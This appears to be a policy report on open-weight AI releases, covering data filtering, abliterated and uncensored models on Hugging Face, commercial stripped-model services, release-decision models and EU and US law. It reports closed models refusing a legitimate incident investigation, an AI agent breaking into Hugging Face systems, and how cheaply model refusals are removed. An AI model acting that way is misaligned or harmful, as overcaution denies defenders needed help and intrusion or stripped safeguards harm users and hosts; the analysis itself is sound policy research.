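| Qwen3.5-9B | 91% | 93% | 99% | 98% |

Sealing helped the smallest Llama model most and gave Qwen3.5-9B almost no protection. The odd result for Llama-3.1-8B may have arisen because the sealed model stayed useful for longer under attack, so later, higher scores counted. That would still be good for the attacker. When the defender had the attacker's exact facts, the five-round score for Qwen3.5-9B fell to 45%, but a publisher can't expect to have those facts.

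Li and colleagues also tested the method on a 7-billion-weight model that already had the hazardous knowledge. After 125 steps of retraining, it answered 34.1% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. But a model defended with RMU scored almost as low, at 34.8%. Because RMU failed easily in other studies, this attack was probably too weak to show much about sealing.

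Attacks also loosen the seal. In a 2-billion-weight Qwen model, sealing lowered the average slope of the selected gates from 0.40 to 0.31, and ten rounds of attack brought it back to 0.37. The model could still learn economics normally, and it kept some of its protection afterwards. Li and colleagues ran each of these detailed tests only once and didn't test an attacker who retrains a model from scratch.

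### Knowledge from outside the model

An operator can give a model the dangerous knowledge it lacks by supplying a textbook or connecting it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model would then add little, since a person could run the same search. This argument understates the risk if the model can also explain the results and adapt them to the user's problem.

A model trained without dangerous knowledge might still be worse at finding the right material. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own subject better than novices do, but they know of no direct test of whether the same holds for large models. They also know of no tamper-resistant defence against search tools.

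### Skills with good and bad uses

Filtering is much harder when the dangerous ability is a general skill. The ransomware in the earlier example encrypts files, and so does backup software. A model that had never seen code for encrypting files or sending them over a network would be a poor programmer. If published attack tools were removed from the training data, the model would be less familiar with them but could still combine ordinary programming skills into an attack. Hospital security staff also need a model that can find flaws in software. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open question for filtering.

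Biology has a milder version of this problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the choice as keeping some dangerous text or losing some useful text. It tests a method that steers knowledge of a subject into chosen weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did.

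Another approach is to filter passages instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing the whole document discards useful text. Neither approach solves the problem for programming, where the same code can serve harmful and harmless purposes.

### A well-funded actor

The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the amount they were trained on. A government or large company could train for far longer and pay experts to collect the documents that were filtered out. There is no published evidence that filtering would stop either.

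Filtering could still deny this organisation a shortcut, because finding the documents, checking them and retraining the model takes much of the expertise it hoped to get from the model. But if it succeeded, it could then share the retrained weights, as people already share copies of models with their safeguards removed.

### Where absence is plausible

| Ability | Could a publisher keep it out? | Reason |
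|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge about biological weapons | Plausibly, against attackers without good documents | Relatively few documents teach it, and the 6.9-billion-weight models stayed ignorant under long attacks |
| Specialist knowledge about chemical weapons | Perhaps | It is similarly specialised, but *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology |
| Modelling viral proteins | Only until someone fine-tunes the model | The missing sequences are public |
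| One narrow topic in a science the model otherwise learns | Doubtful | Casper and colleagues cite evidence that filtering works better on whole fields |
| Hacking | Not without losing useful programming skills | Ordinary code teaches much of it |
| Abusive text and willingness to help with harm | No | They need little precise knowledge |

The last row may explain some conflicting results. Models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts found in few documents, but not general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They haven't tested this hypothesis directly.

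### What publishers disclose

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025, one from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety:

| Publisher and model | What the documentation contains |
|---|---|
| IBM, Granite-3.3 | A dedicated section |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | A paragraph |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-Nano | A paragraph |
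| Microsoft, Phi-4 | A paragraph |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | One to three sentences |
| Google, Gemma 3 | One to three sentences |
| DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, EXAONE-Deep and Llada-8B | No mention |

Some of these passages describe data for later training, so a mention of filtering doesn't always mean that the publisher filtered the pretraining text. A publisher that doesn't mention filtering may still have done it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers' public statements about filtering and found that none explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, by what method or how it had checked the result.

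Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a filter worked. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, but they can't compare it closely with successful cases because model documentation often leaves out how much data the developer removed.

Publishers of biological models have been more specific about what they left out. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of the DNA model Evo 2 excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes.

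## Stripped models in circulation

Outside laboratories, people strip open-weight models and share the results online, mostly through Hugging Face. The simplest way to count these models is to search the site for labels such as "abliterated". *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News, and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) both give such counts. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a peer-reviewed study from October 2025, used a much longer list of search terms. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for models without safeguards by tracing the models and datasets each one came from.

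| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2024 | Abliterated models | About 600 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of a popular stripping tool | More than 6,500 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Matches for any of 18 search terms | 8,608 |
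| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models of all kinds in late October 2026, so even the largest of these counts would be less than 0.4% of that total.

### Why the counts disagree

The September 2025 figure is higher because the search was wider, so the table doesn't show a fall between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't imply that anyone removed a model's refusals. The two outlets behind the 2026 figures probably also searched in different ways, since the July count covered three labels and the May count only one, yet the July total was barely higher.

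The tenfold rise since 2024 may also overstate the growth in stripped models, because people have changed how they strip them. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US government, found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those stripped by other methods, according to WXXI News. A search for "abliterated" misses many earlier models that people stripped by fine-tuning and called "uncensored".

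Some stripped models have no label that identifies them as stripped. Lin and colleagues describe one whose page doesn't mention its lack of safeguards but names a training dataset full of harmful content. Searches of Hugging Face also miss private copies and models on other sites.

Other errors push the counts up. People may compress a stripped model in several ways and upload each version separately, so one stripped model can appear many times. Some labels are also misleading. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announced "uncensored" versions of two models but said the company had kept their restrictions on harmful topics. The abliterated copy of Llama-3.2-1B that Han and Takahashi tested still refused almost as often as the original.

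### Who publishes them

The 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* came from 1,303 accounts. A repository is a page that holds a model's files, and the study counted each one as a single model, although some hold several compressed versions. Most of the accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams. The largest account hosted 18.5% of the repositories, while the top five received 60.6% of recorded downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%. Several of the busiest accounts appear to belong to people who routinely convert models into other formats, so the largest publishers didn't necessarily remove the refusals themselves.

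New uploads grew fastest in the second half of 2024, with jumps after major open-weight releases, and slowed in 2025. About half of the models were based on Meta's Llama. But the share based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 16.6% of models created before March 2025 to 32.1% of those created afterwards, and the share based on Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. The share based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. The study suggests that Phi's refusals may be harder to remove, though lower demand for Phi would also reduce its share.

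Most of these models were small. The most common size was about 8 billion weights, and more than half of the repositories used a file format designed for home computers. People now strip much larger models too. In late October 2026, the models trending on Hugging Face included an abliterated copy of a DeepSeek model with over 700 billion weights. DeepSeek had last updated the original 11 days earlier. An "uncensored" version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for the original.

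The 20 modified models in the study complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, which is probably a fair indication of how willing such models are to answer. The 50 prompts were mostly plain requests, and in a sample of 300 answers, an AI judge agreed with the author 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. The study counted errors and nonsense as refusals, which would make the models look slightly safer than they were.

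### Stripping a model without expertise

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, published tests of stripped versions of Meta and Google models. The newspaper used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The modified models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, according to the report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

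This is good evidence that removing refusals no longer takes much skill. But the published account includes no compliance rates and no mention of any expert check of whether the answers were correct. Google replied that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its own models before release. Meta declined to comment.

The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. These are his own figures. He also claimed to have stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

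### Evidence of criminal use

Lin and colleagues' study is the most systematic attempt to connect models without safeguards to cybercrime. They began with 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 171 datasets labelled as censored or uncensored. They mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face were related to one another and to the datasets, for example through fine-tuning, merging or compression. They then used a machine-learning program to predict from these links which of the other models lacked safeguards.

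The researchers tested a random 84 of the 11,598 models they identified, and all were uncensored. The list is probably accurate by their own definition, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could be as high as about 3.5%, or 400 models. Their definition is broader than "stripped" because it includes models that nobody trained to refuse. Their most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model with over 19 million downloads.

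To find out how people used these models, Lin and colleagues searched three kinds of places:

| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Seven directories of AI tools | 52 web applications running on uncensored models |
| GitHub, a site for sharing code | 229 open-source applications that use them, mostly for uncensored chat |
| Three underground forums | 32 listings related to them |

The web applications offered erotic role-play and storytelling, uncensored chat, and help with hacking and malicious code. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. On the forums, experienced users shared scripts and instructions for building cheap alternatives to commercial crime chatbots.

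Lin and colleagues classify erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, which makes the scale of crime hard to judge. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse, but an application for erotic stories about adults may be legal. The 32 forum listings are more direct evidence of criminal interest, though there are few of them.

The other evidence is anecdotal. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for Weidmann's tool. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries less about the information these models provide than about the encouragement they give. He describes abliterated models responding cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further towards violence.

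### Legitimate uses

Security staff want models that will write attack code so they can test their own systems. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, says models without safeguards can help with this kind of research and with catching criminals. Hunter says law enforcement may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. A model that will write harmful text can also produce training examples for the filters that detect it.

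Refusals sometimes block legitimate work. After Anthropic released its closed model Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Some of those customers may want a stripped model for the same tasks.

Andy Arditi's group discovered the refusal direction that abliteration relies on. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about models with their safeguards removed.

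### What downloads and forum posts can't show

The repository study recorded 43.1 million downloads of modified models, but it had no download figures for about a tenth of the repositories. By comparison, one popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads.

Neither figure shows how many people use these models. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and someone who rents a new machine each day may download the same model each time. The figures can also undercount users, since one downloaded copy can serve a whole company or a criminal service with thousands of customers.

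Download counts also can't show what anyone did with a model, since they count security researchers, novelists and fraudsters alike. People do describe their intentions on forums, but they also boast and lie there. Even a true account of using a stripped model in a crime wouldn't show that the model made the crime possible, because the offender might have found the same help through a search engine or a jailbreak.

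Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, as Stokel-Walker reports. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once Anthropic had removed its safeguards. These results make misuse of stripped copies plausible, but none of these studies measures how many attacks or other crimes such copies have caused.

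### A stripped model as a paid service

In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many hosted models. Most people who wanted a stripped model had to run it themselves. Customers of a paid service that hosts stripped models don't need hardware that can run a large model.

Abliteration, a company founded in Palo Alto in 2025, offers such a service. It launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, about a month after Z.ai released the original. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it. The company says it exists to help defenders, who need to reproduce what attackers do.

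The service keeps some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm and can't produce images or video. The company's terms, in *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, allow security work only with written permission from the target system's owner. Customers can add their own rules through a filter that allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request, but a customer who intends harm can make those rules permissive.

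Abliteration seems to enforce its terms weakly. According to SC Media, it had not yet introduced robust identity checks in September 2026. The company says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts, but its main sales page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, also advertises "zero retention by default", which would make repeated misuse hard to spot. But because Abliteration hosts the model, it could start keeping records or add stricter filters at any time.

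Critics object that the company sells dangerous abilities to almost anyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies can do this without regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market in similar services. Some security firms find the product useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

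Abliteration also claims that removing refusals leaves GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding skills unchanged. That may be too optimistic. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the abliteration technique has uncertain results on the largest models and often makes them perform worse.

### Hugging Face's policy and practice

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, it also requires uploaders to take steps to prevent certain misuse, including the generation of child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. The company can remove content and suspend accounts.

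The prohibition on cyberattack models depends on what a model is designed for, and a stripped model usually has no single purpose. Weidmann says abliteration simply turns a model into "an answering machine". On that view, a general-purpose stripped model doesn't break the rule even if it will write ransomware on request. GitHub similarly bans material that directly supports active attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

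This reading would explain why most stripped models stay online, but Hugging Face doesn't apply even the narrow rule consistently. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. A month later Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. Other accounts marketed models for cyberattacks, and one model's creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one model.

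Part of the explanation may be that Hugging Face, according to Lin and colleagues, acts against uncensored models only when users report them. The company said in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that it encouraged users and uploaders to resolve conflicts together and would intervene "only when necessary". That approach works badly for stripped models, since the people who download them have little reason to complain.

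The non-profit AI Forensics found a similar problem with image tools in mid-2026, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Hugging Face prohibits sexual images made without consent, but seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on Spaces, its cloud service for running models, accepted a request to undress a woman in a test picture. Only 3% of the tools in the audit checked their output. Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over downloaded files because the tools run on its own service.

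Stricter enforcement on Hugging Face would also miss many copies. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified there had already spread to five other hosting sites. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if hosting sites start removing abliterated models.

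## Does removability make open release too risky?

Once stripped copies of a model have spread across several hosting sites, nobody can withdraw them all. One argument holds that a publisher should therefore decide on a release as if it were releasing the stripped version:

1. People can cheaply remove a model's refusals.
2. Defences outside the weights don't bind an unwilling operator.
3. So releasing a model also releases its stripped version.
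4. The stripped version adds marginal risk, on top of what people can already get elsewhere.
5. Nobody can undo a release.
6. So the decision to release should rest on what the stripped version can do.

This argument doesn't rule out open release. If a model could do little harm without its refusals, the publisher can release it.

### Removing the refusals and running the result

All 21 models in TamperBench became very harmful under at least one attack, which weakens the objection to the first premise that publishers can train refusals to be harder to remove. Publishers may do better by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. That already counts in a release's favour, because the argument's test is what the stripped version can do.

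The second premise matters less if few people can run the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. Someone without that hardware has to use a hosted service, whose operator can install filters. But a criminal group can rent the chips, and a company can sell access to a copy with its safeguards removed, as Abliteration does with GLM-5.3. The cost of hardware therefore keeps casual users, but not well-funded ones, from running the largest models privately.

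### Safeguards that still deter casual misuse

The third premise leaves out people who could remove a model's safeguards but won't bother, and people who don't know how. Refusals still work on both groups. Commey's economic model of release decisions includes this effect and gives a condition under which removable safeguards are worth having.

The model distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunistic ones, who misuse whatever is easy to get. It assumes that the sophisticated ones always remove the safeguards, so they gain equally from a release with safeguards and a release without. The difference in social welfare between the two releases is

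$$W_s - W_u = \frac{\delta m - \beta f d + b_s - b_u}{\rho} + I_u - I_s$$

where $s$ stands for the release with safeguards and $u$ for the one without. The other terms are:

- $m$ is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards, and $\delta$ is the share of it that safeguards deter.
- $d$ is the capability that defenders gain from the release, and $\beta$ is the yearly harm that each unit of it prevents.
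- $f$ is the share of that defensive value lost because the safeguards get in the way of legitimate work.
- $b_s$ and $b_u$ are the yearly value of other benefits, such as privacy and competition.
- $\rho$ is the discount rate. Dividing a constant yearly amount by $\rho$ gives the present value of receiving it forever.
- $I_s$ and $I_u$ are one-time losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights.

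The safeguards are worth having if the result is positive. In an invented example, opportunistic misuse would cost 10 a year and safeguards deter 60% of it. Defenders gain 20 units of capability, each of which prevents 1 unit of harm a year, and the safeguards waste 10% of that. Other benefits are 29 with safeguards and 30 without, the discount rate is 0.25, and the one-time losses are 10 with safeguards and 12 without:

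$$\frac{0.6 \times 10 - 1 \times 0.1 \times 20 + 29 - 30}{0.25} + 12 - 10 = 14$$

Now suppose stripped copies become so easy to find that the safeguards deter only 20% of opportunistic misuse:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 10 - 1 \times 0.1 \times 20 + 29 - 30}{0.25} + 12 - 10 = -2$$

The safeguards now do more harm than good because they still hinder defenders but stop few misusers. With these numbers, they have to deter at least 25% of opportunistic misuse to be worth having.

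This reversal assumes that defenders keep using the original model, but they can download a stripped copy too. If doing so cut $f$ by two-thirds, the result would be about 3 and the safeguards would be worth having again. So the answer depends partly on whether misusers or defenders switch to stripped copies more readily.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model. Anyone can find thousands of stripped models by searching Hugging Face, so deterrence is probably weaker than it would be if misusers had to remove the refusals themselves. But it is unlikely to be zero, and the third premise is too strong if it means that everyone who gets the original in effect gets the stripped version.

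### What similar models already make possible

Withholding a model reduces misuse only if the people who would misuse it can't get something similar. Kapoor and colleagues, whom Commey cites, argue that analysts should compare an open model's risk with that of its substitutes. By that standard, another ordinary chat model with 8 billion weights would add very little risk. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, also objects that restricting access won't stop sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities.

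Commey's model estimates how much a release adds to a group's expected capability after $t$ years:

$$\Delta C = q\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $q$ is how useful the model is to the group, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the group finds an adequate substitute, for example by building one, stealing one or downloading a rival's release. The factor $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the probability that the group still has no substitute.

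Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, an adversary would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps defenders more because they are more likely to still lack a substitute.

Rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders reverse this result. Release then adds 0.82 to the adversaries, nearly four times the 0.22 it adds to the defenders. Opportunistic attackers can't build or steal a substitute, so they gain almost the full value of $q$ unless a comparable open model is already available.

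Commey doesn't claim to know the real rates. The lag between closed and open models doesn't determine them, because a group may need much longer to find a model, get it running and use it for an attack or a defence.

The most capable open model is a hard case for the objection about substitutes, because no other open model matches it. A closed model with the same abilities isn't a full substitute either, since its provider can filter requests and ban users. The closed model may also cost more. Commey reports that AISI used advertised prices to estimate the cost of a long run on a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates leave out labour and other costs of a real attack.

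Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide a growing risk. Ten successive publishers could each correctly say that their model was only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if the tenth was far more dangerous than anything available before the first. A publisher can reduce this problem by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the open models of a particular year.

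### Defenders and the Hugging Face intrusion

Defenders can use open models too, so a release that helps attackers may still reduce harm overall. Supporters of open release often cite Hugging Face's response in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its production systems. Hugging Face says its response team tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models through their commercial services, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then used a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2 to finish analysing more than 17,000 recorded events and identify which credentials the attack had affected. Self-hosting also kept the evidence inside the company.

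This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can block urgent defensive work. But it is one case, described by a company whose business depends on open models, and Hugging Face didn't name the closed models. Commey points out that nobody ran a matched comparison, so the case doesn't show how often closed models refuse such work or how much difference GLM-5.2 made. Commey also doesn't mention any change to GLM-5.2's refusals, so the case supports access to open weights more clearly than access to stripped models.

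Defenders might also get this help without a public release. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with extra logging and later review. Alternatively, an operator of critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model with non-public weights on its own machines. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model ready for work the hosted models refuse.

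The attack came from closed models. OpenAI found that an internal research model, running with reduced safeguards, was the main driver. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent the intrusion, but it let OpenAI stop running the model afterwards.

The balance between attack and defence probably differs by field. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a model to find a flaw and write a patch, though the patch protects nobody until people install it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, expects a worse balance for defenders in biology. In *Our position on open-weights models*, he worries that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to produce. A good example from cybersecurity is therefore weak evidence about whether defenders would have the advantage in biology.

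### Releases that nobody can undo

Restricting access can cause irreversible harm too. Someone can steal a closed model's weights, or a government can take control of its provider. Commey includes such losses when comparing release policies, and restricted access is the best policy in fewer of the cases tested when the losses are assumed to be larger.

The power to withdraw a model is also a risk for the people who rely on it. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after an order from the US government. A company with its own copy of an open model doesn't face that risk.

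Still, irreversibility is a reason to test an open model for longer before release. Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth 20, but there is a 5% chance that its stripped version would cause losses of 200. Releasing it now has an expected value of

$$20 - 0.05 \times 200 = 10$$

Suppose three more months of testing would reveal any danger for certain and reduce the benefits by 2. The publisher could then release the model only if it was safe, and the expected value would be

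$$0.95 \times 18 = 17.1$$

Waiting is better than releasing now, and releasing now is better than never releasing. If the tests caught the danger only half the time, waiting would still be worth 12.55. But even with perfect tests, waiting stops being worthwhile once the loss from delay reaches about 9.5, so the example doesn't justify holding a model back indefinitely. A hosted provider has less reason to wait because it can withdraw the model if a danger appears later.

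The objections so far also weaken the argument's conclusion. Commey argues that two equally capable models can warrant different release decisions, for example if adversaries already have a substitute for only one of them. A publisher needs worst-case testing to learn what the model can do without its safeguards, but it also needs to know who would gain that ability, what they could already do and how much the release would help everyone else.

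### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published a letter supporting open weights while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the letter's full text.

The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They say openness also improves safety because many researchers can examine a model and fix its weaknesses, while a few closed models would be single points of failure. They want more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

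The signatories accept that a publisher loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. This is a reasonable argument against a general ban, but it doesn't settle whether a publisher should release a particular model with dangerous abilities. The letter doesn't specify a level of capability at which a publisher should withhold a model. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but if a harm is demonstrated through a released model, that model's weights are already public.

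### Anthropic's position

Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed barring US companies from using Chinese models, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

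Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which he notes would be dangerous whether or not their weights were open. He also worries that people will use powerful open models for cyber or biological attacks. He proposes keeping advanced chips away from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

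Amodei rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In its statement, Anthropic calls for rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. This is close to the release argument's conclusion, but a testing requirement reduces risk only if the tests cover copies with their safeguards removed and failing them has consequences.

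Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. But commercial interest doesn't predict every company's position. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter supporting open-weight models, although most of their own models are closed.

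### Staged and conditional release

Some researchers want publishers to release weights in stages or only under certain conditions. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai recommends staged release for models with an intermediate level of risk. CFG rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes a combination of technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation across society.

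A publisher can first give the model to selected defenders, so that they can fix their systems before the public release. Commey calculates the probability that a defender deploys its protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the weights become public:

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, $\lambda$ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and $\tau$ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95, a three-month head start succeeds 42% of the time. Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after its launch. Moonshot didn't reserve those 11 days for defenders, but even if it had, the head start would have succeeded only 7% of the time.

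A longer head start doesn't help much if defenders are slow. With a deployment rate of 0.5 and a substitution rate of 4, a year's head start gives only an 11% chance of success. Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, rather than to a date.

Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and repeated the exercise with wider ranges for those assumptions.

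| Policy | Welfare under baseline assumptions | Share of cases where it is best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.07 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Hosted or restricted access | −1.46 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Widening the ranges raised the share for restricted access from 18.3% to 32.3%, which shows that any case the model makes for or against open release depends largely on its assumptions. The patterns are more informative. Restricted access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and adversaries find substitutes slowly, while open weights with safeguards do better when many independent defenders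 can make good use of them.

### The EU AI Act

A law can bind the publisher, the operator or the host (a company that distributes the files or supplies the computers). Rules for publishers can take effect before the weights spread. Rules for hosts can make copies harder to find or run, and rules for operators work mainly on people the authorities can identify.

The EU AI Act mostly binds publishers. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must normally document the model for regulators, inform businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A publisher is exempt from the first two duties if it uses a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, architecture and usage information public. A licence that restricts who may use or modify the model doesn't qualify, even if the weights are public.

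The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Whether or not the weights are open, publishers of these models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test the models, including by attacking them.

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version and take on duties for the changes. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Removing refusals uses far less, so someone who does this and uploads the result usually won't become its provider.

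The Act also has rules for "deployers", who use AI systems under their own authority, but those rules don't cover personal, non-professional use. A hospital that runs a stripped model may therefore have duties that a hobbyist doesn't. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses a model to commit a crime, but authorities usually can't enforce it until the person has attempted or committed one.

### US federal policy

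The Trump administration supports open weights and relies mainly on voluntary measures. An executive order in June 2026 set up a scheme giving the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House told companies in August that the reviews would exempt open models. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the scheme covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. The government may add open models later if their capabilities jump.

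The exemption leaves out open models, for which testing before release matters most because a developer can't patch or withdraw every copy afterwards, as a provider can with a closed model. One defence of the exemption is that open models usually trail closed ones that the government could already have examined. But the public uses those closed models with filters and account monitoring in place. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

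In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary, though such commitments can influence what courts and regulators later regard as reasonable conduct. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which publish open weights, but not the Chinese publishers of the leading open models.

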